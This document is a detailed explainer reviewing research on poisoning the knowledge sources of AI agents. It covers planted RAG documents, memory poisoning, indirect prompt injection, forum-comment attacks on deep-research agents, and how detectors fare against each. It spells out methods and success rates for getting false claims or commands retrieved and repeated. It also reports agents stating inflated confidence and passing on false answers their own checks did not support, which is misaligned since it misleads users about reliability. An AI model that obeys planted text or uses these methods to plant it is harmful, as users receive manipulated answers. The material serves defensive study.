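# Knowledge Base Poisoning of AI Agents at Web Scale

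## How agents use outside information and how it can be corrupted

Knowledge base poisoning is planting or altering content in a source that AI agents consult, so that agents that find it reach a conclusion or take an action that an attacker wants. An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. Its knowledge base is any body of text or data that it consults, from a company's private document store to the open web. Outsiders can write to much of this material, since anyone can publish a web page, and members of the public edit wikis and post in forums. An agent that uses it therefore relies on people whom neither its user nor its developer knows.

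### From a request to an answer

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains how ChatGPT searches the web using the example of a user who asks for good restaurants nearby. ChatGPT may infer from her IP address that she is in San Francisco, rewrite her question as a query about top restaurants there, and send it to a search provider. If it has saved from earlier conversations that she is vegan, it may search for vegan restaurants instead. After it receives the first results, it may send narrower queries.

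The search returns passages, and the system places them in the context window, the text that the model reads before it writes. The window also contains the user's question and the developer's instructions. Retrieval is finding passages that match a query and placing them in the window. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is answering from those passages as well as from what the model learned in training. In the restaurant case, the model then writes a recommendation with links. ChatGPT can also show available tables from booking services such as OpenTable, which the user can select and confirm, so a false statement about a restaurant can lead the user to book a table there.

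Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the same loop. The model decides when to search, reads the results, searches again if it needs to, and answers with citations. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. Newer versions of the tool let the model discard irrelevant results before they reach the context window. This reduces the amount of text in the context but offers little protection against poisoning, because a false page about vegan restaurants is still relevant to a question about them.

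Deep-research agents, which read many sources and write long reports with citations, run the loop for longer. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey from Peking University (Luo, Chen et al., 2026), divides the agents' work into four stages: retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation. Planning matters because what an agent has already read affects what it looks for next. During evidence integration, it decides which claims to accept. The survey separates this from retrieval because fetching a bad page and believing it are different failures. For example, an assistant might read a false restaurant review but discount it. Poisoning experiments therefore need two measures: exposure, meaning that the poisoned content reaches the agent, and the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted.

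### Document stores, the live web and memory

The simplest knowledge base is a fixed document store, such as a company's manuals and policies. In the standard setup, the system searches it once per question, using the question as the query, and returns a short answer. An attacker must first get text into the collection. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2026) describes two ways to do this. The attacker can put the text on a public page that the operator's software copies, or in a file on a shared wiki or document store that the agent indexes automatically.

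Anyone can easily publish text on the live web, but it is hard to make an agent retrieve that text for a chosen question. Luo and colleagues point out that research on fixed knowledge bases usually assumes an attacker who knows the question, can inspect the retrieval system and faces only one round of retrieval. A deep-research agent writes and revises its own queries, a commercial search engine ranks the results, and there may be tens or hundreds of rounds. The other pages the agent reads dilute the influence of a single planted page. But if that page affects the agent's plan, later rounds can amplify its influence, leaving one wrong conclusion among dozens of sound citations in the final report.

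Memory differs from both because the agent writes it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every session of the coding agent Claude Code starts with a fresh context window, and that the user's instructions and the model's own notes carry over. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a workplace assistant that shares its memory from public channels across the whole workspace.

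An agent that saves notes on what it reads can save false information. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five agent memory designs with four language models, in 16 scenarios where misleading material arrived by email or calendar invitation. The material entered memory in about 98% of trials, and in about 60% it changed what the agent did when the user later made an ordinary request. The most resistant design, with rates from 28% to 63% depending on the model, treats memories as examples of past work rather than established facts. The tests used small or inexpensive models in a simulated working week with no defence switched on, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest agents. Any agent that saves claims without recording their source should still be vulnerable to the same mechanism.

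### Obeyed instructions and believed falsehoods

A corrupted source can mislead an agent in two ways. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which the source contains an instruction that the agent follows as though its user had given it. In the restaurant case, a page might contain a command to AI assistants to recommend one restaurant, perhaps in text that browsers do not display. Researchers have found similar hidden commands on real websites. Models are vulnerable to this because, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) puts it, an agent "cannot tell instructions from data by position alone", so text from a tool can redirect it as easily as text from the user.

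A source can also contain a false claim. For example, a page may say that a restaurant has an all-vegan kitchen when it does not. Nothing on the page is addressed to the agent. The agent does what its user asked and believes the claim, meaning only that it passes the claim on as fact. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this with a false claim about himself, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his little-read personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest, and got ChatGPT to repeat the ranking.

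The distinction matters most for defence because many filters look for instructions, which a false claim doesn't contain. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to read a user's question together with the retrieved text and flag commands that do not belong there. The model caught 99.4% of attacks in Rai's own test set, but flagged only two of 300 false passages (0.7%) from PoisonedRAG, a published attack on fixed document collections.

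The second set of passages also came from outside the detector's training data, and any detector may do worse on unfamiliar material. A simpler filter in the same study helps to separate the two possible causes. It only matches suspicious phrases and learned nothing from the training data, yet its detection rate fell from 68.8% to zero. Before its special training, the detector's small model had flagged 14.3% of the false passages, so training it to spot commands seems to have made it less likely to flag anything else. Rai treats the result as a limit of the detector's scope and recommends a separate check on factual consistency.

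Torres and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked a ChatGPT model to screen their material. It caught 85% of the texts that gave orders, but only 6% of those that described false facts or made polite requests. Because the second group mixes two kinds of text, the 6% is not a detection rate for false claims alone. The gap still suggests that the model was reacting to a commanding tone. A second filter, trained for the purpose, caught nothing in either group.

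Better filters may well catch more injected commands, and there is plenty of room for improvement. *Passing the Test You Trained On* shows that widely used detectors miss almost every injected command in the output of agents' tools when operators set them to raise false alarms on only 1% of harmless text. False claims pose a different problem. Luo and colleagues argue that a research agent's purpose is to draw conclusions from data, and a defence that separates instructions from data leaves false claims in that data. They also cite an experiment in which entirely true but distracting evidence, which even a perfect filter for false claims would let through, lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average.

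Some attacks combine features of instruction injection and false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), from the University of Illinois, describes false data disguised as data the agent has reason to trust, such as a label stating where a message came from. This data causes the agent to act wrongly without giving it an instruction. The study reports such vulnerabilities in browsing and coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

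Knowledge base poisoning corrupts what an agent reads while it is in use and leaves the model unchanged. It differs from training data poisoning, which alters the text a model learns from, so the damage is in the model and remains even when the agent looks nothing up.

### Four dimensions of scale

A command hidden in one email that one assistant reads once affects one task for one user, and it is cleared from the context window when the session ends. The same command could have a much larger effect if placed elsewhere, and the effects can differ along four dimensions.

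The reach of a corrupted source depends on how many agents read it and how many different questions lead to it. A personal note has one reader, a company wiki may serve every assistant in the firm, and a popular public page may serve agents from many developers. A page about one restaurant's opening hours is relevant to very few questions, while a general guide to eating out in the city can come up for vegans, tourists and people planning a birthday. Agents that write their own search queries extend a page's reach further, because they can find it through any of those queries, even if it doesn't match the user's question.

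The third is how long the poisoning lasts. A poisoned page works until someone corrects it and search engines and stored copies are updated. A poisoned entry in an agent's memory can outlast the page it came from. Luo and colleagues also describe a loop in which an agent's report, once published on the web, becomes a source for the next agent.

The fourth dimension is how many sources agree. Most research agents rely on the model to judge credibility from signs of authority, consistency and timeliness. Several pages that make the same false claim look consistent even if one person wrote them all. This false agreement also undermines defences that compare passages and accept the majority claim, because they assume that most retrieved passages are not poisoned.

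A rough estimate of the number of misled answers is the number of runs on questions where the source could turn up, times the share of those runs with exposure, times the share of exposed runs in which the attack succeeds. In a hypothetical case with 10,000 runs, 5% exposure and 20% success, 100 answers would be misled. More readers, more questions and more time all increase the number of runs, while agreement mainly increases the success rate. Experiments that insert a planted page directly into the search results fix exposure at 100%, so their success rates do not measure how often an agent would have found the page unaided.

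An attack's scale does not depend on whether it uses commands or false claims. A command can last for months if it gets into an agent's memory, while a false claim in a single email may have no effect. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant such commands in assistants' memory for advertising. It identified more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, behind website buttons that offer an AI summary. Each prompt was meant to make the visitor's assistant remember the company as one to trust or recommend.

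### Kinds of trap and levels of attacker

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks on agents into six categories by the part of the system they target. Cognitive State Traps, the category that directly concerns knowledge sources, target memory and learning. They include false statements planted in retrieval collections, memory entries that look harmless until a later task retrieves them, and corrupted examples or feedback that an agent learns from during use. Attacks on collections and memories stand out because they can persist "across distinct sessions and users".

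Semantic Manipulation Traps target an agent's reasoning and partly involve knowledge sources. They include slanted or authoritative-sounding wording that sways an agent's conclusion without an explicit command. In the other four categories, a web page or document mostly serves to deliver the attack. Content Injection Traps exploit perception by hiding commands where software reads but people do not look. Behavioural Control Traps use explicit commands to override safeguards or extract private data. Systemic Traps exploit the tendency of many similar agents to react the same way to one signal. Human-in-the-Loop Traps manipulate the person who supervises the agent.

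The evidence for the six types of trap is uneven. In an X post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Matija Franklin wrote that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories more theoretical. The evidence for poisoned collections and memories is stronger and comes from several experiments.

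Where the DeepMind categories describe targets, Luo and colleagues grade attackers by what they can reach.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: there is no attacker | An agent invents a reference |
| C1 | Publish their own pages | A content farm |
| C2 | Edit existing pages on other people's sites | A forum comment or wiki edit |
| C3 | Place entries in search results | An advertisement or compromised search proxy |
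| C4 | Send requests to the agent | A user who disguises a harmful request as research |
| C5 | Observe queries or network traffic | A search provider |
| C6 | Control part of the agent's supply chain | A crawler, tool server or sub-agent |

Luo and colleagues order the levels from weakest to strongest, but only loosely, since a C5 attacker can watch everything but cannot change anything. Levels C1, C2, C3 and C6 are the ones relevant to poisoning. Of the 34 studies in the survey, 23 assume an attacker who publishes new pages, three consider one who edits existing pages, two consider control of search results, and none examines the supply chain. That count excludes studies of closed document stores, and an employee with upload rights to a company's store does not fit neatly into any of the levels.

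The levels also leave out what the attacker knows. An attacker who can only publish pages has a much easier task if they know the exact question an agent will face than if they can only guess at the topic. Luo and colleagues want researchers to report both the attacker's access and the attacker's knowledge, because success rates from different experiments can't be compared without them.

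## Planted documents in a fixed collection

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) was one of the earliest measurements of poisoning in a fixed document store. Its attacker cannot read the collection or query the model, but can add a few texts to the collection and knows the exact question a user will ask. The attacker also picks one false answer to that question in advance, which makes it easy to count how often the attack works.

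### Two conditions for a planted text

The systems in these tests search by embedding. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, and the retriever returns the k texts whose lists are closest to the question's. Let D be the original collection, G the planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ G) the k texts that the retriever returns for a question Q. A planted text P has to meet two conditions to produce the false answer R:

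- Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ G). The search returns the planted text for the target question.
- Generation: LLM(Q; {P}) = R. The model gives the false answer when it reads the planted text.

The generation condition is a simplification because it treats P as the only text the model reads. In practice the model reads everything the search returned, and the attack succeeds only if LLM(Q; E(Q; D ∪ G)) = R. A planted text can meet both conditions and still fail because a genuine passage retrieved with it is more convincing.

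A planted text must be retrieved, which corresponds to exposure, and then make the model generate the false answer, which corresponds to success after exposure. Zou and colleagues showed that an attack needs both by testing texts designed for only one of these conditions. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled every place in the results, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't adapted to the search filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts designed for both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

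### Five texts among millions

For the main experiment, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three question sets and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They added five planted texts per question to the matching collection, and the system read five texts before answering. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on an early kind of search agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching.

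| Question set | Texts in the collection | Correct answers without attack | False answers, PaLM 2 | False answers, GPT-4 | False answers, search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 92% | 52% |

Five planted texts can be effective in a collection of millions because the model receives only the few texts the system retrieves. Planted texts made up between 89% and 100% of those results, so the model usually received five versions of one false claim and almost nothing to contradict them. When the system retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Genuine passages clearly help, though 41% is still high for a claim that nine-tenths of the retrieved texts don't support.

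The attack depends heavily on the attacker knowing the question, but not its exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question in five ways and ran the attack again with the original planted texts. Success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Differences in wording may also help explain the search agent's lower rates, since an agent writes its own queries, which can differ more from the original question than a paraphrase does.

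The attacker also needs write access, and a human check on new documents would stop some of the planted texts. In a test for *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language research judged 600 documents. They marked 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG texts as suspicious, but only 14.7% of the texts from the paper's own newer attack, so a reviewer who catches PoisonedRAG texts may still miss these.

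### Whether the search finds the text at all

The PoisonedRAG texts nearly always reached the model because the researchers had written them to match a known question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Chang, Bao and colleagues measured what happens without that preparation. In each of 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, they planted one text for each of 100 ordinary questions and checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. Text they had not adapted to the search never did. After they adapted it automatically, the search returned it almost every time on most of the collections. Chang and colleagues therefore call retrieval the bottleneck, and their results suggest that an attacker can get past it only by adapting the text to the search.

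The zero applies only to hidden instructions, the kind of text Chang and colleagues planted. Such instructions have little in common with a question about, say, travel expenses, while a false statement about travel expenses is already on the right subject. Without being adapted to the search, the PoisonedRAG texts filled 36% of the places in the results on MS MARCO, 48% on Natural Questions and 99% on HotpotQA. False claims are therefore probably easier to get into the results than injected commands, as well as harder to filter.

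In tests by Chang and colleagues, planted text was harder to retrieve when it competed with relevant documents. Collections of several million documents were as vulnerable as small ones. The similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document predicted whether the planted text would be retrieved better than collection size did. On MS MARCO, that similarity was about 0.82 when the planted text was not retrieved and 0.75 when it was. A question about a famous restaurant with hundreds of good reviews should therefore be harder to poison than one about a new café that nobody has written about.

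*SilentRetrieval* seems to contradict this, because in its tests both retrieval and attack success fell as the collection grew. But *SilentRetrieval* enlarged a single collection, which added more documents that could compete for the same questions. Across 11 unrelated collections, the larger ones do not necessarily contain more competing documents. The choice of retriever also matters. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), the rate at which planted text reached the top 20 results differed substantially between retrievers.

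Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. Many commercial systems combine it with keyword search or use another model to reorder the results, so the near-perfect retrieval rates may not hold in those systems.

### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent that can search again has a chance to notice that something is wrong, and Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested whether it does. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two OpenAI models that anyone can download, and answered questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that is hard even for people. A typical question lists several facts, and the agent has to find the fictional character or company that fits them all.

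Salesforce needed a collection it could control, so it used the setup that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built for this benchmark in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Its collection contains 100,195 documents, including evidence that human annotators checked for each question. The retriever was BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

Salesforce collected the false answers by running four models from OpenAI and Google on BrowseComp with web search and recording their mistakes. It kept 641 questions, each with its right answer and one of these wrong ones. The larger gpt-oss model then wrote documents supporting the wrong answers. The false claims are plausible because a capable model had already given each one without any attacker. For the same reason, an agent could occasionally give the "planted" answer without seeing the planted document.

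In the most controlled test, Salesforce placed the false document in the results of one of the agent's first five searches. The agent gave the document's false answer about 80% of the time, whichever search returned it. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero for both models. The larger model did slightly better when the document appeared in the fourth or fifth search, after the model had already gathered some evidence, but its accuracy stayed well below its normal level of just over 20%.

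The next tests added documents to the collection without ensuring that the agent would find them. With one document per question, written to match every detail of the question, the 120B agent gave the false answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. In a less targeted version, Salesforce split each question into three separate facts and planted a document for each fact. The agent then gave the false answer 18.5% of the time. The 641 documents in the first version made up about 0.6% of the collection, and the 1,923 in the second made up about 1.9%.

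The less targeted version is meant to represent an attacker who knows the subject but not the question, but it does so only partly because the three facts still came from the question. An attacker who had to guess which facts users would ask about would presumably do worse than 18.5%, which is best read as the result for an attacker who guessed well.

After finding a planted document, the agents also ran far fewer searches and reported higher confidence in their answers. Salesforce describes this change as a switch from looking for information to checking the document they had found. Agents often found no support for the false answer when they checked, but gave it anyway.

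So a user can't rely on an agent's stated confidence as a warning. Even on the clean collection with BM25, Chen and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average. The fall in searches is more worrying, because an agent would find the genuine evidence by searching further. In the same clean tests, the model made about 10 searches per question at medium effort and 19 at high effort. A planted document that ends the search early removes most of those chances to correct the mistake.

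### How often the agents found the document

The gap between 80% and 22.9% comes mostly from runs in which the agent never met the planted document. Since the share of false answers is exposure times the success rate after exposure, the two figures allow a rough estimate of exposure:

0.229 = exposure × 0.80, so exposure ≈ 0.29

If the 80% rate also held for agents that found the document by themselves, they found it in roughly 29% of runs. Salesforce did not report this figure, which is inferred from two separate experiments. An agent that finds the document later, after reading good evidence, may be harder to convince than one that receives it at a fixed point in its first five searches. If the success rate after exposure were 60%, the overall success rate of 22.9% would imply exposure in 38% of runs. If it were 100%, the implied exposure would be 22.9% of runs, which is the minimum unless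 some agents gave the false answer without seeing the document.

If 29% of agents had been exposed at random and all of them had answered wrongly, accuracy would have dropped from 21.9% to about 15.6%. It actually dropped to 9.0%. Exposure may have been more common than 29%, with some exposed agents giving a wrong answer other than the planted one. Alternatively, the planted documents may have mainly reached agents that were searching well, since a query good enough to find the real evidence is also good enough to find a document that claims to fit every detail of the question. If so, the attack did the most damage on questions the agent would otherwise have answered correctly.

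The false answer appeared in 22.9% of runs, but accuracy fell by only 12.9 percentage points, so many of the planted answers must have appeared where the answer would otherwise have been wrong or missing. The attacker succeeds either way, but the user loses less accuracy than the success rate suggests.

### How far the Salesforce result carries over

The clean accuracy of 21.9% is low, and an agent that can't find the right answer has little evidence to weigh against a false one. The low accuracy is partly due to the model. With the same BM25 search on the full benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured 29% for gpt-oss-120B at high effort and 56% for GPT-5. Salesforce may also have made the test harder by selecting questions that at least one of four stronger models had got wrong.

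The retriever accounts for another part. Given the full question as its query, BM25 put only 1.2% of the relevant evidence in its top five results, compared with 14.5% for a modern embedding retriever. That retriever raised gpt-oss-120B from 29% to 43% and GPT-5 from 56% to 70%. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that even the small gpt-oss-20B reached 48% to 53% with a better retriever.

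It is hard to tell whether a better retriever would help or hinder the attack. It would show the agent more genuine evidence, which should lower the success rate after exposure, but it might also find the planted document more often. BM25 already favors a document that repeats every detail of a question, because such a document shares many words with the agent's queries. An embedding retriever could also favor a less specific document that uses different words. Salesforce tested only BM25, so its 22.9% figure doesn't show which effect would be larger.

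The success rates also depend on how each study counted successes. Salesforce counted a success only when the agent's answer matched the false answer exactly. An answer that added a middle initial to the same name would count as a failure, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer. When they checked responses by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%.

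The looser rule can cause larger errors with models that discuss conflicting evidence. A model that writes "one source says Tuesday, but this is wrong" has mentioned the false answer without accepting it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, use a second model to judge whether each response endorses the false answer or only mentions it. They found that the choice of rule can change which defence performs better. Small differences in success rates between papers that use different rules therefore mean very little.

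### Stronger models

Tests on 2026 models address some of these limits, though none repeats the Salesforce experiment exactly. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack with a single planted text on eight models, using only questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 46% of the questions from Natural Questions, 46% from HotpotQA and 30% from MS MARCO. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 55%, 66% and 40%.

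These rates are far below the 97% for GPT-4, but most of the difference probably comes from planting one text instead of five. With one text, even Mistral-7B, a small model, gave the false answer only 61% to 73% of the time. Across the three question sets, the four cheaper models averaged about 55% and the four more capable ones about 43%. Newer models aren't always more resistant. GPT-4o had lower rates than the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on all three sets. Resistance to one attack also doesn't carry over to others, since another published single-text attack had success rates of 69% to 91% on GPT-5.5.

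All of these systems searched once. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested agents that search repeatedly. Without an attack, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1 answered between 68% and 93% of questions correctly on two sets of multi-step questions. The researchers then placed a false document in the search results. A crude type, made by a fixed rule that swaps some facts for others, succeeded in at most 8% of cases. A more persuasive type succeeded in 5% to 55%, depending on the model and test condition.

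That is well below the 80% that Salesforce measured for documents placed in the results, which supports the suspicion that weak agents and hard questions raised the Salesforce figure. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that uses agents' responses to improve. It generally did more damage than the fixed attacks, so low rates for fixed attacks may not last once attackers adapt.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on product advice instead of factual questions. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages, and let the agents search and open pages for up to ten rounds. In runs where the agent had seen a page about an invented brand, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended that brand 30% to 52% of the time and GPT-5.6-sol 33% to 48%, depending on how credible the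 pages looked. Weak recommendations such as "worth considering" counted.

A false claim can enter product advice more easily than a factual answer, because a list of good fitness trackers can include one more product, while a factual question usually has one right answer. The product-advice rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from BrowseComp. Even so, strong commercial models from 2026 still passed on planted claims in a large share of the runs where they encountered them.

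Bi and colleagues also compared repeated searching with a single search on two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Repeated searching lowered the rate of false recommendations in every comparison, including those limited to questions where both versions had seen planted pages. But the agents seldom used the extra searches to check a suspicious brand. With ordinary instructions, they obtained new evidence about the brand from an independent page in only about 2% of the runs where they had seen it. Salesforce similarly found that agents could search further but mostly didn't after finding a satisfying page.

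*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to Salesforce's, an experiment cited by Luo and colleagues that used true but distracting evidence. The researchers changed a detail in each question so that it had a different answer, then added documents that correctly answered the changed question. On BrowseComp-Plus, where they put these documents in the collection itself, the agent built on Tongyi DeepResearch gave the changed question's answer to the original question 36% of the time, though the rate varied widely between runs. GPT-5 mini did so 29% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 5%. Gemini's accuracy rose from 43% to 52%, apparently because it sometimes used the extra documents as clues.

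The records of these runs help explain why models differ so much. On another benchmark, the search showed extracts from the added documents to both Tongyi and Gemini in all 100 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, while Gemini did so in two. An agent that sees a planted page in its search results but doesn't open it is much more likely to ignore it. A single figure, such as the 29% estimated for Salesforce, doesn't distinguish between seeing a page in the results and opening it.

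### One text, one question

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote each planted text for a particular question, and such texts have little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to their poisoned Natural Questions collection, planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. Salesforce needed 641 specific documents to get about 147 false answers from its larger agent. An attacker who wants to mislead many people this way has to predict many questions and write a text for each, unless they can change a page that agents already find through many different queries.

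## One editable page that reaches many questions

Tingwei Zhang, Hal Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech found in *Deep-research agents can be poisoned via user-generated content* (May 2026) that differently worded questions on a topic lead deep-research agents to the same few pages that the public can write on, mostly forum threads. Someone who adds a sentence to one of those pages can reach the agent without knowing what users will ask or which searches the agent will run. This is the C2 attacker in Luo and colleagues' scheme, whom few studies consider.

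### How often a page comes back

The Cornell researchers wanted questions where people look for advice and official sources are scarce. They had a language model reword each starting question ten times, then tested 176 questions in 11 single-topic clusters. The topics include cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrencies and dating apps for divorced men over 50.

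A page's recurrence is the share of questions in a cluster for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence of page u = (questions for which the agent retrieves u) / (questions in the cluster)

In a made-up cluster of ten questions about leaving a gym contract, the agent retrieves one forum thread for seven questions, a video for three and a lawyer's blog post for one, so their recurrences are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. One comment on the thread could reach all seven questions, while PoisonedRAG, which uses five texts per question, would need 35 texts.

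The researchers measured recurrence in three open-source research systems. STORM interviews simulated experts with different perspectives, Co-STORM runs a discussion among several agents, and OmniThink builds a mind map of the topic. All three used the same Google search service and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. User-generated content, meaning pages the public can add to or edit, made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses they retrieved. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of that content. Most of the rest came from YouTube and Facebook, so wiki pages made up only a small share.

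The study counts a page as recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions in a cluster, which is a low threshold. STORM had 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and each system had some in at least ten of the 11 clusters. A few pages recurred far more often. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions, as many as the product-comparison cluster contains. Of Co-STORM's 54 pages, 37 also recurred in STORM, so one comment could reach users of both. These two systems share a search service and much of their code, however, so they are likely to overlap more than unrelated products would.

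Every question in a cluster is a rewording of one, two or three starting questions, so recurrence here shows how consistently a page turns up when a question is reworded, not whether it would also turn up for other questions about, say, internet providers. Three clusters, on Comcast, Amazon cancellation and dating, account for 108 of STORM's 163 recurring pages, partly because the first two contain more questions than most. For weight-loss supplements, no system had more than one recurring page. The researchers suggest that sites such as those of health authorities fill the results there.

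### From retrieval to recommendation

For the attack itself, the researchers changed web responses inside their own test system and left the live web alone. When an agent retrieved a chosen page by itself, their software added a short passage promoting an invented product or service to the end of the text that came back. When the agent didn't retrieve the page, nothing changed. An agent could therefore learn of the invented name only from the altered page, and no unexposed run mentioned it. That makes the arithmetic simple:

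Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M|E]

E is exposure to an altered page, and M is a mention of the promoted name in the final report. If the name were a real brand, the formula would need another term for reports that mention the brand even though the agent was not exposed to the planted text.

Suppose an attacker alters the gym thread, and the agent repeats the planted claim in 40% of the reports for which it reads the thread. With a recurrence of 0.7, Pr[M] is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, or about three of the ten questions. Recurrence is only an estimate of exposure, because the agent can write different searches when it gets the same question again, and the search engine can rank the results differently.

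The table gives the measured values in the same form, as exposure × mention after exposure = mentions in all runs, rounded to whole percentages. In the first three rows, the agents saw only the short extract that a search engine shows for each page. In the last row, they received whole Reddit threads.

| Altered content | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page, extract only | 61% × 51% = 31% | 76% × 49% = 37% | 57% × 38% = 22% |
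| Up to three pages, extracts only | 66% × 62% = 41% | 88% × 52% = 46% | 79% × 42% = 33% |
| One whole forum community, extracts only | 67% × 61% = 41% | 90% × 57% = 51% | 86% × 23% = 20% |
| Up to three pages, full threads | 36% × 53% = 19% | 76% × 41% = 31% | 62% × 30% = 18% |

The study's abstract mislabels its best-known figure, 38% to 51%, as the share of reports that cite the planted text after a change to one page. The results table and introduction show that it is the share of exposed runs whose reports mentioned the product. Across all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the altered page and 22% to 37% mentioned the product. The abstract also gives 30% to 53% as citation rates for altering an entire Reddit community, but these are mention rates among exposed runs in the full-thread test.

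A report can cite an altered thread without naming the product, because it may be citing something an honest user wrote there. Co-STORM stores every extract it retrieves without filtering, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run, but it named the product in only about half of them.

The researchers conclude that exposure, not persuasion, is the bottleneck. That is right for Co-STORM's citations, but their figures suggest the opposite for mentions. In the one-page test, all three systems were more likely to retrieve the altered page than to repeat its claim once they had retrieved it. Co-STORM's mention rate would have risen from 31% to 51% if it had retrieved the page every time, and to 61% if it had instead repeated the claim whenever it retrieved the page.

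Altering more pages raised exposure in every system and usually raised mentions too, except in OmniThink. OmniThink selects the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, so a planted passage must rank among those three to be used in that section. When the researchers altered a whole community, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86% but its mentions fell to 20%, below the rate for altering a single page.

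### Short extracts and full threads

The first three rows assume that the planted text appears in the search extract, which favors the attacker. The researchers added about 13 words to an extract of about 25, so the planted text was roughly a third of what the agent saw from that page. On the real web, the search engine chooses which words go into the extract, and it may never include a new comment in a long thread.

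The full-thread test avoids the problem. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of threads with a median length of around 1,000 words, and the planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Mentions after exposure were only 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the three-page extract test. Exposure fell more in Co-STORM, from 66% to 36%, probably because it reads at most 1,000 words in each turn of its discussion and the planted text came last. A comment near the top of a thread might have been more effective. The overall rates of 18% to 31% are the study's best guide to how a comment on a real thread could affect these three systems, if it stayed up and search engines indexed it.

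Results also varied by topic. In the one-page test, the systems named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of exposed runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to accept an unfamiliar name where it fits the discussion, and less likely to accept an unknown investment. Most clusters had only 11 questions, so one run can shift these rates by nine points or more.

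GPT-4o-mini is also a weak model by the standards of late 2026, but there is little evidence that newer models are harder to fool. In Bi and colleagues' tests on product advice, strong models from 2026 recommended invented brands at rates close to those in the Cornell study. The two studies differ in many ways, but neither suggests that a stronger model ignores an unfamiliar product just because it has seen the product on only one kind of page.

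### Questions about supplements

The two supplement clusters in the main test showed almost no exposure, but agents recommended a fake compound 10% of the time in a separate test with questions more like those people ask on forums. The researchers took Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take a particular compound and had a model turn each into a question that someone might type into a research agent. The compounds were mainly research peptides and drugs taken to slow ageing, which are popular in those communities but have little formal evidence behind them.

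That is lower than most of the mention rates above, but advice to take a substance is a stronger result than a product's name in a list. The contrast with weight loss also fits the earlier evidence on competing documents. Health agencies publish much more about losing weight than about an obscure peptide, so a forum thread about the peptide competes with fewer documents.

### Commercial products

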